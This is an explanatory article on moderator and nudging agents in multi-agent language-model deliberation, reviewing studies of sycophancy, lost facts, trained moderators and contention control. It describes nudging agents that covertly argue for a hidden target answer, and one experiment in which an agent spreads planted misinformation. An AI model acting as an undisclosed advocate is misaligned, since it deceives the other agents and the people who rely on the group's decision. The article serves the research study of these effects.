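# Moderator agents and nudging agents in multi-agent deliberation: when a neutral mediator helps and when it biases outcomes

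## How agents deliberate, and what a moderator or a nudging agent adds

In multi-agent deliberation, several instances of a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, discuss a question over a number of rounds before settling on an answer as a group. Each instance, called an agent, gives reasons, reads the other agents' reasons and may change its position. Most of the research literature calls the method multi-agent debate, although the agents usually try to find a shared answer rather than win. Early work applied it to arithmetic and factual questions. Researchers now also use it for policy questions, with agents standing in for stakeholders or politicians.

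Designers sometimes add a moderator or a nudging agent to the group. A moderator, often called a facilitator in studies with people, has no assigned position and summarises, clarifies or manages the discussion. A nudging agent receives a target answer in advance and argues for it without disclosing the assignment. Either one can shift what the group decides. Steering means any such shift, intended or not. It is hard to tell when steering improves a decision and when it only pushes the group towards somebody's preferred answer.

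### The discussion loop

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, described the loop that most later work follows. Several copies of a model first answer the same question independently. Software then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's prompt, asks for an updated response, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) specifies that in round *t* each agent receives the question and every agent's response from round *t* − 1, including its own. After the last round, a majority vote over the agents' latest responses gives the final answer.

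A word problem from Du and colleagues illustrates the loop. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answered that there were 225 gems in total, and the other gave the correct answer, 595. After reading the other solution, the first agent corrected its number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and arrived at 560. One round later it agreed with 595, in a message that contained no new calculation. The same behaviour would also have spread a wrong answer through the group.

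On average, discussion helped in these early tests. With three agents and two rounds, Du and colleagues measured 81.8% correct answers in arithmetic, against 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that never read each other's work. On grade-school word problems, discussion beat the majority vote by only four points (85.0% against 81.0%), which is about the size of the error margins.

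Agent discussions usually end in a vote, but they can also end in consensus or a moderator's decision. In *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), agents talked for up to five rounds and stopped early if they reached consensus. If they didn't, a moderator read the full history and selected the final answer. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), agents solving logic puzzles voted, and a supervising agent broke ties. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes the typical protocol as independent answers, then debate rounds, then a majority vote.

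### Every role is a prompt

Becker (2024), in *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving*, defines agents as prompted instances of a language model. The underlying model is normally instruction-tuned, which means its developer trained it further to follow instructions and give responses that people rate highly. Text placed before the discussion gives each instance its role, such as sceptic or senator. In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) wrote eight such prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that holds to its own reasoning to a "peacemaker" that seeks agreement even if accuracy suffers. They produced the whole range without retraining the model.

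A moderator is a language model, like the agents it moderates. Becker notes that moderators usually remain neutral "by prompting or architectural design", so neutrality is an instruction that the model may follow well or badly. The roles differ mainly in what they read and what they add to the discussion.

| Role | What it reads | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | The question, its own last answer, the others' answers and reasons | A revised answer with reasons |
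| Moderator | Usually the whole discussion so far | A summary, a clarification, a question, or a choice of who speaks next |
| Mediator | All stated positions | A draft statement or proposal meant to be acceptable to all sides |
| Adjudicator | The whole discussion, or a digest of it | The final answer, sometimes also the decision to stop |
| Nudging agent | What a participant reads, plus its target answer | Arguments for the target, in the form of an ordinary contribution |

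A moderator fits naturally between two rounds. *GroupDebate* (2024) describes a variant in which a summary of the collected responses replaces them in every agent's prompt to shorten it. A summariser in that position has considerable power, because any argument it leaves out is lost to every agent. Omissions do less damage if the agents also receive the original messages.

Mediators and adjudicators do more than manage the exchange. The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, which writes statements of common ground for people who disagree. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* discusses it at length. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) is an adjudicator in the table's terms. After each round, a trained model either continues the debate or stops it and issues the answer.

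A nudging agent is one of the participants. The others receive its messages in the same format as everyone else's and cannot see its prompt, so nothing shows them that it was instructed to advocate a position. The Virginia Tech thesis *Toward Deliberative AI* (2025) proposed both moderation and nudging as strategies for structuring debates.

### What the added agent is supposed to repair

Sycophancy is agreeing with others without a good reason. To measure its effect, Yao and colleagues took the cases in which agents disagreed at the start and at least one was right, and counted how often the group failed to end in unanimous agreement on the right answer. Two copies of the model Qwen3-32B failed in 62.67% of such cases on a hard multiple-choice test. This figure includes pairs that stayed divided, so a failure does not always mean that the correct agent gave in.

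Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, came closer to isolating the influence of peers. They compared teams of ten identical small models with agents that received the same request to revise but saw nobody else's answer. Agents in the discussing teams adopted the most common peer answer up to 85.5% of the time. The final vote also discarded correct answers that some agent had already produced, which lowered accuracy by up to 32.3 percentage points. Agents that revised alone did as well or better with far less text. Bertalanič and Fortuna limit their conclusion to small models without assigned roles, a condition that adding a moderator would change.

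Stronger models resist a majority somewhat better. In the puzzles used by Wu and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents that started in a wrong majority switched to the right answer in 34.4% of cases, while the smaller Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases in one of the teams. Part of that gap may reflect weaker reasoning rather than conformity, since either can keep an agent in a wrong majority.

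The second failure is premature convergence, in which a group settles on one position before its members have exchanged the relevant reasons. Psychologists study it with "hidden profile" tasks, in which every member knows some shared facts that favour a wrong option, and each also knows a private fact. The group can identify the right option only by combining what its members know. People do poorly at these tasks. A meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups talk substantially more about what everybody knows than about what only one member knows.

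In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town. The facts they share make two destinations look attractive, one across a bridge and one through a tunnel. One agent knows that the river stands just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The other two hold facts about a supply truck that was heading for the tunnel and a massive fire that blocks it. That leaves only a hill, but no agent can work this out alone. Across 15 models, groups with divided facts reached 30.1% accuracy, while single agents with all the facts reached 80.7%. The agents could reason with the facts but did not bring them up. When the researchers forced every agent to disclose everything in the first round,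 GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% on a subset of 18 tasks.

The third problem is that one agent can dominate the discussion. Becker found that agents that write longer contributions can have disproportionate influence, and Pitre and colleagues measure such dominance with influence asymmetry, a score from 0 to 1 for how concentrated influence is among a few participants. None of these experiments used models released in 2026, so the rates may well differ today.

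### Procedural and outcome neutrality

A moderator is procedurally neutral if it treats all participants and positions by the same rules, and outcome-neutral if the distribution of final decisions is the same as it would have been without the moderator. According to a summary by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, theorists of deliberative democracy ask, among other things, that participants be able to speak and be heard on roughly equal terms and that outcomes be traceable to the deliberation. These requirements concern the procedure and do not rule out a moderator changing the outcome.

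A moderator can treat every agent the same and still affect the outcome. For example, cutting every message to 100 words takes influence away from a long-winded agent, which may change the decision. A moderator can also favor one side without affecting the outcome, if it flatters that side in every summary but the group would have chosen it anyway.

Even a plain vote count can bias a deliberation. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) opens every agent's prompt with the most common answer from the previous round, a "consensus anchor" intended both to reinforce agreement and to draw attention to disagreement. The information is accurate, every agent receives it, and the method favours no particular answer. But if the agents already lean towards the majority, the anchor could entrench an early error.

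Outcome neutrality is a poor goal by itself. A moderator that never changes a decision is useless to a group that decides badly, and any moderator that corrects sycophancy or premature convergence must change some outcomes. An agent's instructions are also a weak guide to its effect on the group. Li and colleagues added a "secretary" that only summarised the disclosed information in each round. Accuracy on their 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 24.1% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 71.3% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In another test, they told one of four agents to dissent, without giving it a target answer. GPT-4.1 groups improved from 23.3% to 49.2%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash groups fell from 88.9% to 30.6%.

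The size of the reversal in the second test may owe much to the choice of tasks. That paper's ablation experiments use three tasks by default, and unaided Gemini groups scored 88.9%, far above the 17.3% that the same model scored on the larger set. Still, the same instruction clearly affects different groups differently.

### Three baselines

A change in the decision only becomes help or bias in comparison with something. Three comparisons are available, and each needs different data.

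The most direct baseline is the group's decision without the moderator. Because the models' outputs vary by chance, the experimenter has to run the same group on the same question many times, with and without the moderator, and compare the two distributions. The difference measures how much the moderator steered the group, but not whether the steering was good. It can also mislead if the moderator adds rounds or text, since a second look at the question may change answers by itself. Isolated revision, as in the experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, is therefore a useful control. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compares the full loop with a vote on the first answers, which serves as a similar control for the discussion as a whole.

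Experimenters can score a group's answer when the question has a ground truth, meaning an answer they count as correct. In mathematics, this is a verified fact. For policy questions, experimenters sometimes substitute a recorded decision, such as how a legislature voted. A group that matches the record has predicted that decision, but has not necessarily made a wise one. Pitre and colleagues therefore compute accuracy only for their multiple-choice benchmark, not for city planning or politics.

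The last baseline is what the participants would decide if all their information were pooled. To measure it, the experimenter gives every participant all the facts and asks again. In a trial with human groups, Li and colleagues found 12.5% correct choices before discussion, 38.5% after it and 60.4% among people who had all the facts from the outset. The difference between the last two figures is the room a good moderator would have had to improve the outcome. Outside the laboratory, nobody holds the complete list of facts. Participants with identical information may also disagree because they want different things.

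### One policy question, three verdicts

Pitre and colleagues illustrate their method with a debate among a non-profit organisation, a private company and a government body over whether cities should ban development in coastal zones. The version below adds private information and uses invented details. The three agents can choose a ban, a rule that permits only raised buildings, or no change. All of them know that the zone floods, which favours a ban. Only the non-profit knows that the affected families could not afford housing inland. Only the company knows that raised foundations add little to the cost, and only the government body knows that raised buildings in a neighbouring town survived the last flood. In this example, the city council eventually made no change, and the experimenter uses its decision as ground truth.

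| Decisions in ten runs | Ban | Raised buildings only | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added agent | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Moderator that summarises what agents said | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderator that asks for facts nobody has mentioned | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Nudging agent with the target "no change" | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| All facts given to all agents | 0 | 9 | 1 |

The summarising moderator comes closest to outcome neutrality, since it shifts the outcome in only two runs in ten. But it also takes the group further from what its members would choose with full information, because it repeats the flood risk that everyone already mentions. The moderator that asks for new facts and the nudging agent each shift six runs in ten, in different directions. With the nudging agent, the group matches the recorded decision in seven runs, compared with none for the questioning moderator. If the correct answer is instead the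 one supported by the agents' pooled information, the questioning moderator gets eight runs right and the nudging agent one. The recorded decision could still be the better guide if the council knew something that none of the three agents knew, since pooling the agents' information would not reveal it.

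## Moderators that summarise positions and clear up misunderstandings

Between rounds, software prompts a moderator model with the question, the latest messages and an instruction, and the model writes a summary. The designer has to decide whether to add the summary to the transcript, replace the transcript with it, or send it only to the person who wants the result. Summaries influence people too, and have changed donations in human groups.

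### Three designs

*Plurals* (Ashkinaze, Fry and colleagues, 2025), an early software library for simulated deliberation, lets users assemble a group of simulated citizens, who answer a question separately or after reading one another's answers. A moderator that takes no part in the exchange then summarises their answers, and the summary usually does not feed back into the discussion. Users write the moderator's instructions, pick a template or let the moderator write its own from the task description. One published code example instructs the moderator to select the most novel ideas. Such a summary would probably omit ideas that many of the citizens share.

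In the experiment that used a moderator, conservatives preferred a simulated conservative focus group's ideas for a solar-panel company to those from a single prompt in 88% of trials. This result is weak evidence of the moderator's effect, because the single prompt had neither a focus group nor a moderator. In two experiments without a moderator, liberals preferred the group's output in 69% and 66% of trials, but those experiments used different topics and a stronger single prompt.

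Saraç, Mergen and Kutlu (2025), in *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2025*, used a model to summarise a discussion while it was under way. Five small open models decided whether a tweet contained a scientific claim, referred to a study or mentioned a scientific entity such as a university. Each model first voted independently. If four of the five agreed, the vote stood. Otherwise a sixth model, the chairperson, read the tweet, the definition of the category, the discussion so far and the current vote count. The researchers prompted it to be impartial, summarise the key points, direct the other models to unresolved issues and judge whether the discussion should end. The five models then voted again, for at most five rounds, and the majority decided.

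It is unclear whether members saw the discussion itself or only the chairperson's summary. In the published pseudocode they receive only the summary, but their prompt template has separate fields for the discussion and the summary. If members relied on the summary, they relied on one of the weaker models, because the chairperson, Llama 3.1, scored second-lowest of the six when each classified tweets alone. It also had the vote count when it wrote the summary, which could lead it to present the majority's view as the state of the discussion.

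On 137 development tweets, the council reached an average F1 score of 0.863. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. The better of two team debates scored 0.842, and the best of six single models scored 0.739. On the competition's test set, the council ranked first for references to studies, but only eighth and ninth out of ten for claims and entities. Saraç and colleagues did not run the council without its chairperson, so its advantage over single models could come from voting among five different models rather than from the summaries.

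*ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026) describes a web interface where a person discusses a topic with two language-model participants and a moderator in the same thread. The moderator is prompted to alternate between directives, summaries and clarifying questions, to build on partial agreement, and to avoid forcing the conversation in one direction by suggesting what to discuss next. A separate model, the analyser, maintains a side panel with a summary, points of agreement, open questions and a map of claims and their support. The full thread stays on screen, so the user can check the panel against it.

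The moderator struggled to follow the turn-taking rules in its prompt until the developers enforced some of them in code. The models were also instructed to flag fallacies, but tended to shift the conversation or stress more relevant claims instead. All twelve people who tried the tool agreed that it helped them consider several perspectives, and they found the summaries useful. One said the agents sometimes seemed too closely aligned with the user's own views. The study had no comparison group and did not measure the quality of their decisions, so an ordinary chatbot might have done as well.

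### Two facts for A, three for B

What a summary keeps can change which option a group chooses. For example, three agents must choose between options A and B. All three know the same two facts in favour of A, and each also knows one fact in favour of B that the others don't. If every fact carries equal weight, each agent's own facts favour A by two to one, but the five facts together favour B by three to two.

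In the first round, each agent states everything it knows. The transcript then contains nine statements, because the two shared facts appear three times each and the three private facts once each. Six statements favour A and three favour B. A moderator told to report the main points could reasonably choose the two facts that every agent mentioned. The table gives each agent's count in the next round if the summary replaces the transcript and the agents still remember their own facts.

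| Summary | What the agents count (A to B) | Group's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The two most repeated facts | All three agents: 2 to 1 | A |
| Both shared facts and two of the private ones | Two agents: 2 to 2; one agent: 2 to 3 | Unclear |
| Every distinct fact, once | All three agents: 2 to 3 | B |

The agents also learn from the first summary that the others agree with them, which makes them less likely to give up A. The second summary omits a single fact, and without it two of the three agents can no longer tell which option is better. If the moderator adds its summary to the transcript instead of replacing the transcript with it, the private facts remain available. The agents can then still find B if they count each fact once, however often it is repeated.

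Even a complete list contains only what somebody has said. Suppose each of three agents has an independent 50% chance of mentioning each fact it knows. A shared fact then has a 1 − (1/2)³, or 87.5%, chance of coming up, while a private fact has a 50% chance. All three private facts come up only 12.5% of the time. This may be why the summarising secretary in Li and colleagues' experiment helped GPT-4.1 far less than forced disclosure did.

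### How facts disappear from a discussion

Agents can also lose facts after stating them. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, measured this loss with a framework called DelibTrace. They used 710 moral disputes from Reddit on which human judges disagreed, and 1,044 yes-or-no questions based on news articles. GPT-5 split the background of each case into atomic facts, which are short, individually checkable statements. Cases had 12 to 16 facts on average. GPT-5 labelled about eight of these critical, meaning that leaving them out could change how someone judges the issue. Human annotators matched these labels about 77% of the time.

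GPT-5 then grouped the facts of each case into four partial perspectives. These could overlap and together covered every fact, but none contained all of them. Each agent received one perspective and an assigned stance, yes or no, and wrote an opening post that had to mention all its facts. In three further rounds, each agent read its own last post and those of the agents connected to it, then wrote one paragraph with its updated view. The prompt for these rounds included an instruction to retain its facts as much as possible, but not the original list of facts. After each round, GPT-5 checked which facts and which stance every post expressed.

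The opening posts contained nearly all the critical facts. The next table shows the share of these facts that still appeared in at least one agent's post after three rounds, in groups where every agent read every other agent's posts.

| Model | Moral disputes | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 71.5% |

The greatest loss, about 72%, occurred among GPT-4.1 agents on news questions when each agent read only its neighbours' posts. Wan and colleagues also report that individual agents lost 60% to 85% of their own critical facts, but that measure overstates the loss. It divides the number of original facts an agent kept by the number of distinct facts across its original set and its latest post. An agent that keeps all five of its facts and adopts five from others would score only 50%.

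Rewriting alone explains a small part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts three times without reading anyone else's, they lost 19.2% of the critical facts on news questions, compared with 67.8% in discussion. A tendency to write briefly may contribute. When Wan and colleagues asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini wrote more than Qwen but retained fewer facts.

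The surviving facts were more general than the lost ones. GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts, even when pooled across all agents, gave a misleading picture of the case in 64.5% of the moral disputes and 58.4% of the news questions. After discussion, groups also reached the wrong verdict on 19.2% of the moral cases that had a clear human consensus and that a single model had judged correctly from the full text. The test excluded cases the single model had got wrong, so discussion could not improve on that model's score.

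Meanwhile, the agents' stances converged. Their entropy, which is highest when a group splits evenly and zero when everyone agrees, fell steadily over the rounds. The final majority matched the answer the same model gave on its own in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who read whom. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a pull towards the model's prior leaning. But the model had read the whole background when it answered alone, so a match could equally mean that the group reached the answer the full set of facts supports.

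Telling agents to be stubborn preserved disagreement but had little effect on how many facts survived. On news questions, groups that mixed GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen retained 59.8% of the critical facts. This is close to the three models' average of about 56% in the table, so mixing models may have added little.

In a further test on news questions, false claims survived discussion better than many true ones. One GPT-4.1 agent in each group received misinformation and a stance opposed to the others'. The misinformation appeared in 58.9% of the groups' final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognised every false claim when it had the complete article. The other agents retained 19.3% of the critical facts. Wan and colleagues compare this with 46.5% in groups without such an agent, but that figure matches their result for moral disputes, and the corresponding figure for news questions is 32.2%.

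Wan and colleagues suggest shared evidence ledgers and checks before consensus as future work, but they did not test a moderator. Their results suggest that a moderator should be able to prevent much of the loss by listing the facts from the opening posts, which were nearly complete, and inserting the same list into every later prompt. A moderator that wrote a new prose summary each round might lose facts in the same way as the agents, since it would also be compressing several posts into a paragraph.

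### Rewriting the question and correcting drift

Summaries do not help much when agents disagree because they understand the question differently. In a debate over a ban on coastal development, one agent might take "development" to mean any construction and another only new housing. A moderator that summarised the debate would report two opposing positions, but if it asked the agents what they meant by "development", it might find that both want to stop new housing and allow sea walls.

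Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025), in *CONSENSAGENT*, address both this problem and sycophancy. When triggered, their system, ConsensAgent, rewrites an ambiguous prompt using what the agents have said so far, and the agents continue with the new version. According to *Toward Deliberative AI*, a thesis that also presents the system, ConsensAgent consistently outperformed its baselines on six benchmarks and needed fewer rounds and less computation.

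If answers improve after a moderator rewrites the question, the reason may be that the new wording is easier, not that the discussion improved. A single agent would then benefit too, so a useful control is to give the final wording to one agent, or to several that vote without talking. On policy questions, a rewrite can also steer the group. If the clarified question asks only about new housing, the agents no longer decide on hotels or roads, and a majority for a ban may appear that did not exist under the broader reading.

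A group can also start with a clear question and gradually move away from it, which Becker and colleagues call problem drift in *Stay Focused* (2026). They use DRIFTJudge to detect drift and DRIFTPolicy to give the agents feedback. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) group this method with other systems that monitor discussions, and caution that many of these systems intervene only once a failure is visible. Their own data are modest evidence that instability and drift are connected. After a group began switching back and forth between answers, an agent misread the question in 10.4% of cases, about 1.4 times the rate in comparable debates without such switching.

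To judge whether a discussion has drifted, a moderator needs something to compare it with. For a mathematics problem, this can be the original question. In a policy debate, an agent that raises an unexpected consequence may seem off topic, and a moderator that calls it back could remove the most useful contribution.

### Which failures a summary could repair

Pitre and colleagues ran 7,300 tasks with groups of open models, covering medicine, finance, coding, ethics and questions that require several pieces of evidence. They then analysed the 3,211 runs that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. Language models labelled the errors, and most runs contained several. On a sample of 200 runs, the labels agreed fairly closely with those of human annotators.

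The table lists errors that bear on moderation. Its last column is an inference, because the study did not test summaries.

| Error | Share of failed runs | What a summary could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents keep a wrong framing after a correction | 62.1% | Repeat the correction until someone answers it |
| Agents agree too early | 59.6% | List open objections and unchecked claims |
| Agents ignore a useful correction, test result or warning | 15.4% | Keep it in every later prompt |
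| Agents misread the question | 10.9% | Help only if the moderator reads it correctly |
| Agents ignore or fail to share a tool result or piece of evidence | 9.3% | Preserve it, if anyone has reported it |
| Agents make a numerical error | 4.6% | Nothing, unless the moderator recalculates |
| Agents interpret the task differently from one another | 3.1% | State both interpretations |
| Agents communicate relevant information poorly | 0.9% | Nothing, until someone asks for it |

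Misunderstandings between agents, the problem that clarification most obviously addresses, are rare in these data. Poor information sharing is even rarer, occurring in 29 runs. This is consistent with the large effects in hidden-profile experiments, because agents in most of the tasks here probably had little private information to share.

The two most common errors are also much rarer in successful debates. In a comparison limited to six datasets, agents kept a wrong framing in 60% of failed runs and 8% of successful ones, and agreed too early in 71% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones. Some of the difference may be an artefact, because the model that labelled failed runs knew they had failed, while the outcome was hidden when successful runs were labelled.

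A summary could make either error worse. When the most common interpretation is wrong, a summary that presents it as the state of the discussion repeats it with the apparent authority of a neutral party. Agents who were initially right but in the minority are especially vulnerable. Across all the debates in this analysis, Pitre and colleagues found that the group overrode such agents in 13.5% of cases and ended with the correct answer in only 5.8%. In groups of seven, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. If a summary gave each position space in proportion to its support, a lone dissenter in a group of seven would get a seventh of the text.

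Moderators and supervisors can also cause failures. Pitre and colleagues labelled 42.9% of failed runs "moderator or hierarchy failure", but the name is somewhat misleading because most of these runs involved a group that drifted or kept changing direction. Weak oversight, such as failing to ask the right follow-up question, occurred in 10.8% of all failed runs, and faulty final selection or aggregation in 6.8%.

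The study also tested active clarification. In some runs, a supervisor reviewed the answers, asked clarifying or follow-up questions, gave guidance and made the final decision if necessary. Compared with matched runs, adding the supervisor reduced switching between answers but not the overall failure rate. On a general multiple-choice test, groups of three scored 68% with a supervisor and 67% in ordinary debate. On medical questions, they scored 58% with a supervisor and 65% in the runs that supplied only the question. With about 100 questions per setting, neither gap is strong evidence of a difference. Because the supervisor could also make the final decision, these runs can't isolate the effect of its questions.

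Access to evidence mattered far more. When agents could retrieve documents, the failure rate on two sets of multi-step questions fell from 74.6% to 36.4%. A moderator that only summarises the agents' messages cannot add evidence that none of them has.

The timing of a summary may matter too. Errors peaked in the second round, when agents first read one another's answers, so a summary of distinct reasons and open objections would probably help most before that round. To test whether software could recognise when to intervene, Pitre and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict errors one round ahead, using only changes in the agents' answers and stated confidence. Its predictions of premature consensus were correct in 66% of debates, compared with 53% for GPT-4.1-mini, which read the discussion. A system that never gave a warning would have been correct in 56%. A stronger model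 might do better, but reading every message does not guarantee that a moderator will step in at the right time.

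## Moderators that run the procedure and choose the answer

Besides summarising, some moderators decide the order in which the agents speak, how strongly the agents should disagree, when the discussion ends or which answer is final.

### A moderator that learns when to stop

After each round, the trained moderator in *Meta-Moderator* reads the question and the agents' latest responses, then writes either "CONTINUE", or "STOP" and an answer. The researchers describe this as a loop of monitoring (judging whether the agents have produced enough to support a decision), control (ordering or refusing another round) and adjudication (choosing the answer). The model does all three in a single output. Its prompt forbids explanations, so a reader of the transcript can't tell why it stopped. If it hasn't stopped by the five-round limit, it has to answer anyway.

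In one multiple-choice debate, both agents began with the correct option, "friendship". An untrained moderator asked for more rounds. One agent then argued by elimination for "luxury", and the moderator ended the debate with that answer. After training, the moderator stopped the debate earlier and chose "friendship".

The researchers trained only the moderator. They recorded debates between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 grade-school word problems and 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each round became a separate training example. Software compared the agents' answers with the answer key, and the moderator earned up to three points: one for correct formatting, one for stopping or continuing at the right time, and one for a correct final answer.

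| Does an agent have the correct answer? | Moderator's decision | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Stop with the correct answer | 3 |
| Yes | Stop with a wrong answer | 2 |
| Yes | Continue | 1 |
| No | Continue | 2 |
| No | Stop with a correct answer of its own | 2 |
| No | Stop with a wrong answer | 1 |

For each example, the model generated eight outputs, and the training algorithm made those with above-average scores more likely.

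As a side effect, the points encourage the moderator to decide as soon as it predicts that one of the answers is correct, even if it can't tell which. When the agents disagree and one of them is right, the moderator earns two points for stopping and siding with the wrong agent, but only one for asking for another round. The points also depend only on the current round, so the training signal doesn't reflect whether another round would have helped.

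### How much the training helped

The researchers tested the moderator on new word problems and MMLU questions, and on three benchmarks it was not trained on: 83 problems from AMC (a school mathematics competition), the 500 harder problems of MATH500, and StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer). The table shows the percentage of correct answers when all agents and moderators were copies of Llama 3.1 8B.

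| Method | Word problems | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, reasoning step by step | 83.4 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 62.6 |
| Two agents, vote | 79.0 | 25.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| Two agents, untrained moderator | 79.8 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| Two agents, trained moderator | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| Three agents, vote | 77.4 | 18.1 | 23.6 | 68.2 | 62.8 |
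| Three agents, trained moderator | 83.8 | 22.9 | 35.6 | 72.6 | 66.0 |

A vote between two agents is a weak baseline because two voters can only agree or tie. In the fairer comparison, with three agents, the trained moderator still beat the vote by 3 to 12 percentage points. Its advantage over a single agent was smaller on some tasks. On word problems, two agents and a trained moderator used ten times as much text as one agent reasoning step by step, but got only two more questions right out of 500.

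The results on MATH500 need particular caution. With another small model, Qwen2.5 7B, the researchers measured 15.4% for a single agent reasoning step by step. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.8% for the same model on MATH500. The gap suggests that the scoring software behind the lower figure rejected many correct answers because of their format. The trained moderator raised the vote's score in that setting from 14.4% to 29.4%, but part of the gain may have come from writing answers in a form that the software accepted.

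The gains also depended on which models served as agents. When the same 8B moderator supervised two copies of the larger Qwen2.5 14B, it beat the vote by at most 1.2 points on any benchmark. The gains were larger with Qwen3 30B agents, but the largest was again on MATH500.

The researchers tested each of the moderator's two powers by removing the other. In one version, the debate always lasted three rounds and the moderator only chose the answer. Its accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 72.0% to 62.0%, below that of an ordinary vote. In another version, the moderator decided when to stop and the agents voted on the answer, and accuracy was 66.2%. A moderator with both powers scored highest on every benchmark, though on AMC it tied with a version that left the final answer to a separate, untrained judge. The fixed length may have lowered accuracy because the moderator had learned to answer well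 in the rounds where it would choose to stop, and now had to answer in other rounds too.

### Setting the level of disagreement

A moderator that can only stop or continue a debate cannot control how the agents argue. In *Should we be going MAD?*, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) showed that one sentence added to the agents' prompts, telling them to agree with the others a certain percentage of the time, can make a large difference. They worked with several debate systems, including one in which an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" contradicts it and a judge decides.

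On questions from the US medical licensing exam, tuning this percentage improved the angel-and-devil system by about 15%. Before the change, the system often did worse than the angel's first answer alone, because the devil disagreed even when that answer was correct. But on 50 arithmetic problems with a tempting wrong answer, agents instead did better when told to disagree. A designer therefore needs to know whether the obvious answer is likely to be right before choosing the percentage. These experiments used GPT-3.5, and the best percentage carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral 8x7B.

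A moderator can change the level of contention during the debate instead of fixing it in advance. In MACI, the system presented in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (Chang and Chang, 2025), the moderator has two controls. The first sets how contentious the agents should be. It usually starts at 0.9, where they should challenge each other aggressively, and falls towards 0.5 or lower, where they should build on points of agreement. The second sets a minimum standard for evidence. The moderator discards any argument that falls below this standard and raises it as the debate goes on.

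Both controls respond to the same measurements. In each round, two agents assign probabilities to the possible answers. The moderator measures how uncertain their combined forecast is and how far the two agents disagree, on a scale from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1 (no answer in common). It then compares recent progress with what remains:

progress on disagreement = average recent fall in disagreement ÷ average disagreement before each fall

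It calculates progress on uncertainty in a similar way. When progress stalls, the moderator makes the agents less contentious. It ends the debate if both measures have stalled for two rounds in a row, the evidence meets the current standard, and the agents cite enough of the same evidence.

Chang and Chang illustrate the method with a patient who has dengue fever. GPT-4o proposed dengue at once, while Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested only a "viral infection". As the moderator lowered the contentiousness from 0.9 to 0.7 and then 0.5, disagreement fell from 0.56 to 0.37 and then 0.02. The debate then ended, apparently because the models nearly agreed, although the rule requires disagreement to plateau and it was still falling steeply.

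In 1,500 cases where the models named a disease from symptoms alone, MACI's top diagnosis was correct 77.8% of the time. A vote among 20 answers reached 73.9%, and a debate with a fixed level of contention reached 74.1%. MACI's accuracy fell to 73.9% when the agents stayed contentious throughout, to 71.8% when they were cooperative throughout, and to 72.6% without the evidence-quality filter. Chang and Chang recommend the method for questions with many possible answers, and expect a simple vote to be enough for questions with five or fewer.

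The evidence filter could also remove an unusual fact that changes the diagnosis, because it scores a passage by how closely its content resembles a model of what relevant evidence should look like, not by whether the passage is true. Other language models score the quality of each argument, and their ratings agree only moderately.

In a second test, the moderator's goal was also the measure of its success. Two agents, one with a Democratic framing and one with a Republican framing, rated the political slant of 619 news articles about scandals on a scale from −2 to 2. MACI's ratings were on average 0.12 from the centre, compared with 0.38 for a debate without scheduled contention. Chang and Chang count this as a reduction in bias. But if an article favours one party, a rating near zero is wrong, and a moderator that brings both agents to the centre makes their answer worse.

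### Asking contrarians to agree

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) tested the effect of a moderator's goal more directly. Two copies of gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, debated 100 topics from Reddit's Change My View forum for five rounds. Both had instructions to be contrarian and persuasive. The moderator was neutral in one condition and a "consensus builder" in the other, where it prompted the agents to find common ground.

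To measure agreement, Reza converted each agent's final position into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the two lists were. A score of 1 means the positions are the same. Many debates with the neutral moderator ended with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Fewer debates with the consensus builder scored below 0.7, and most scored between 0.8 and 0.95. Reza gives the distributions but no averages or significance test for this comparison, so the size of the shift is uncertain.

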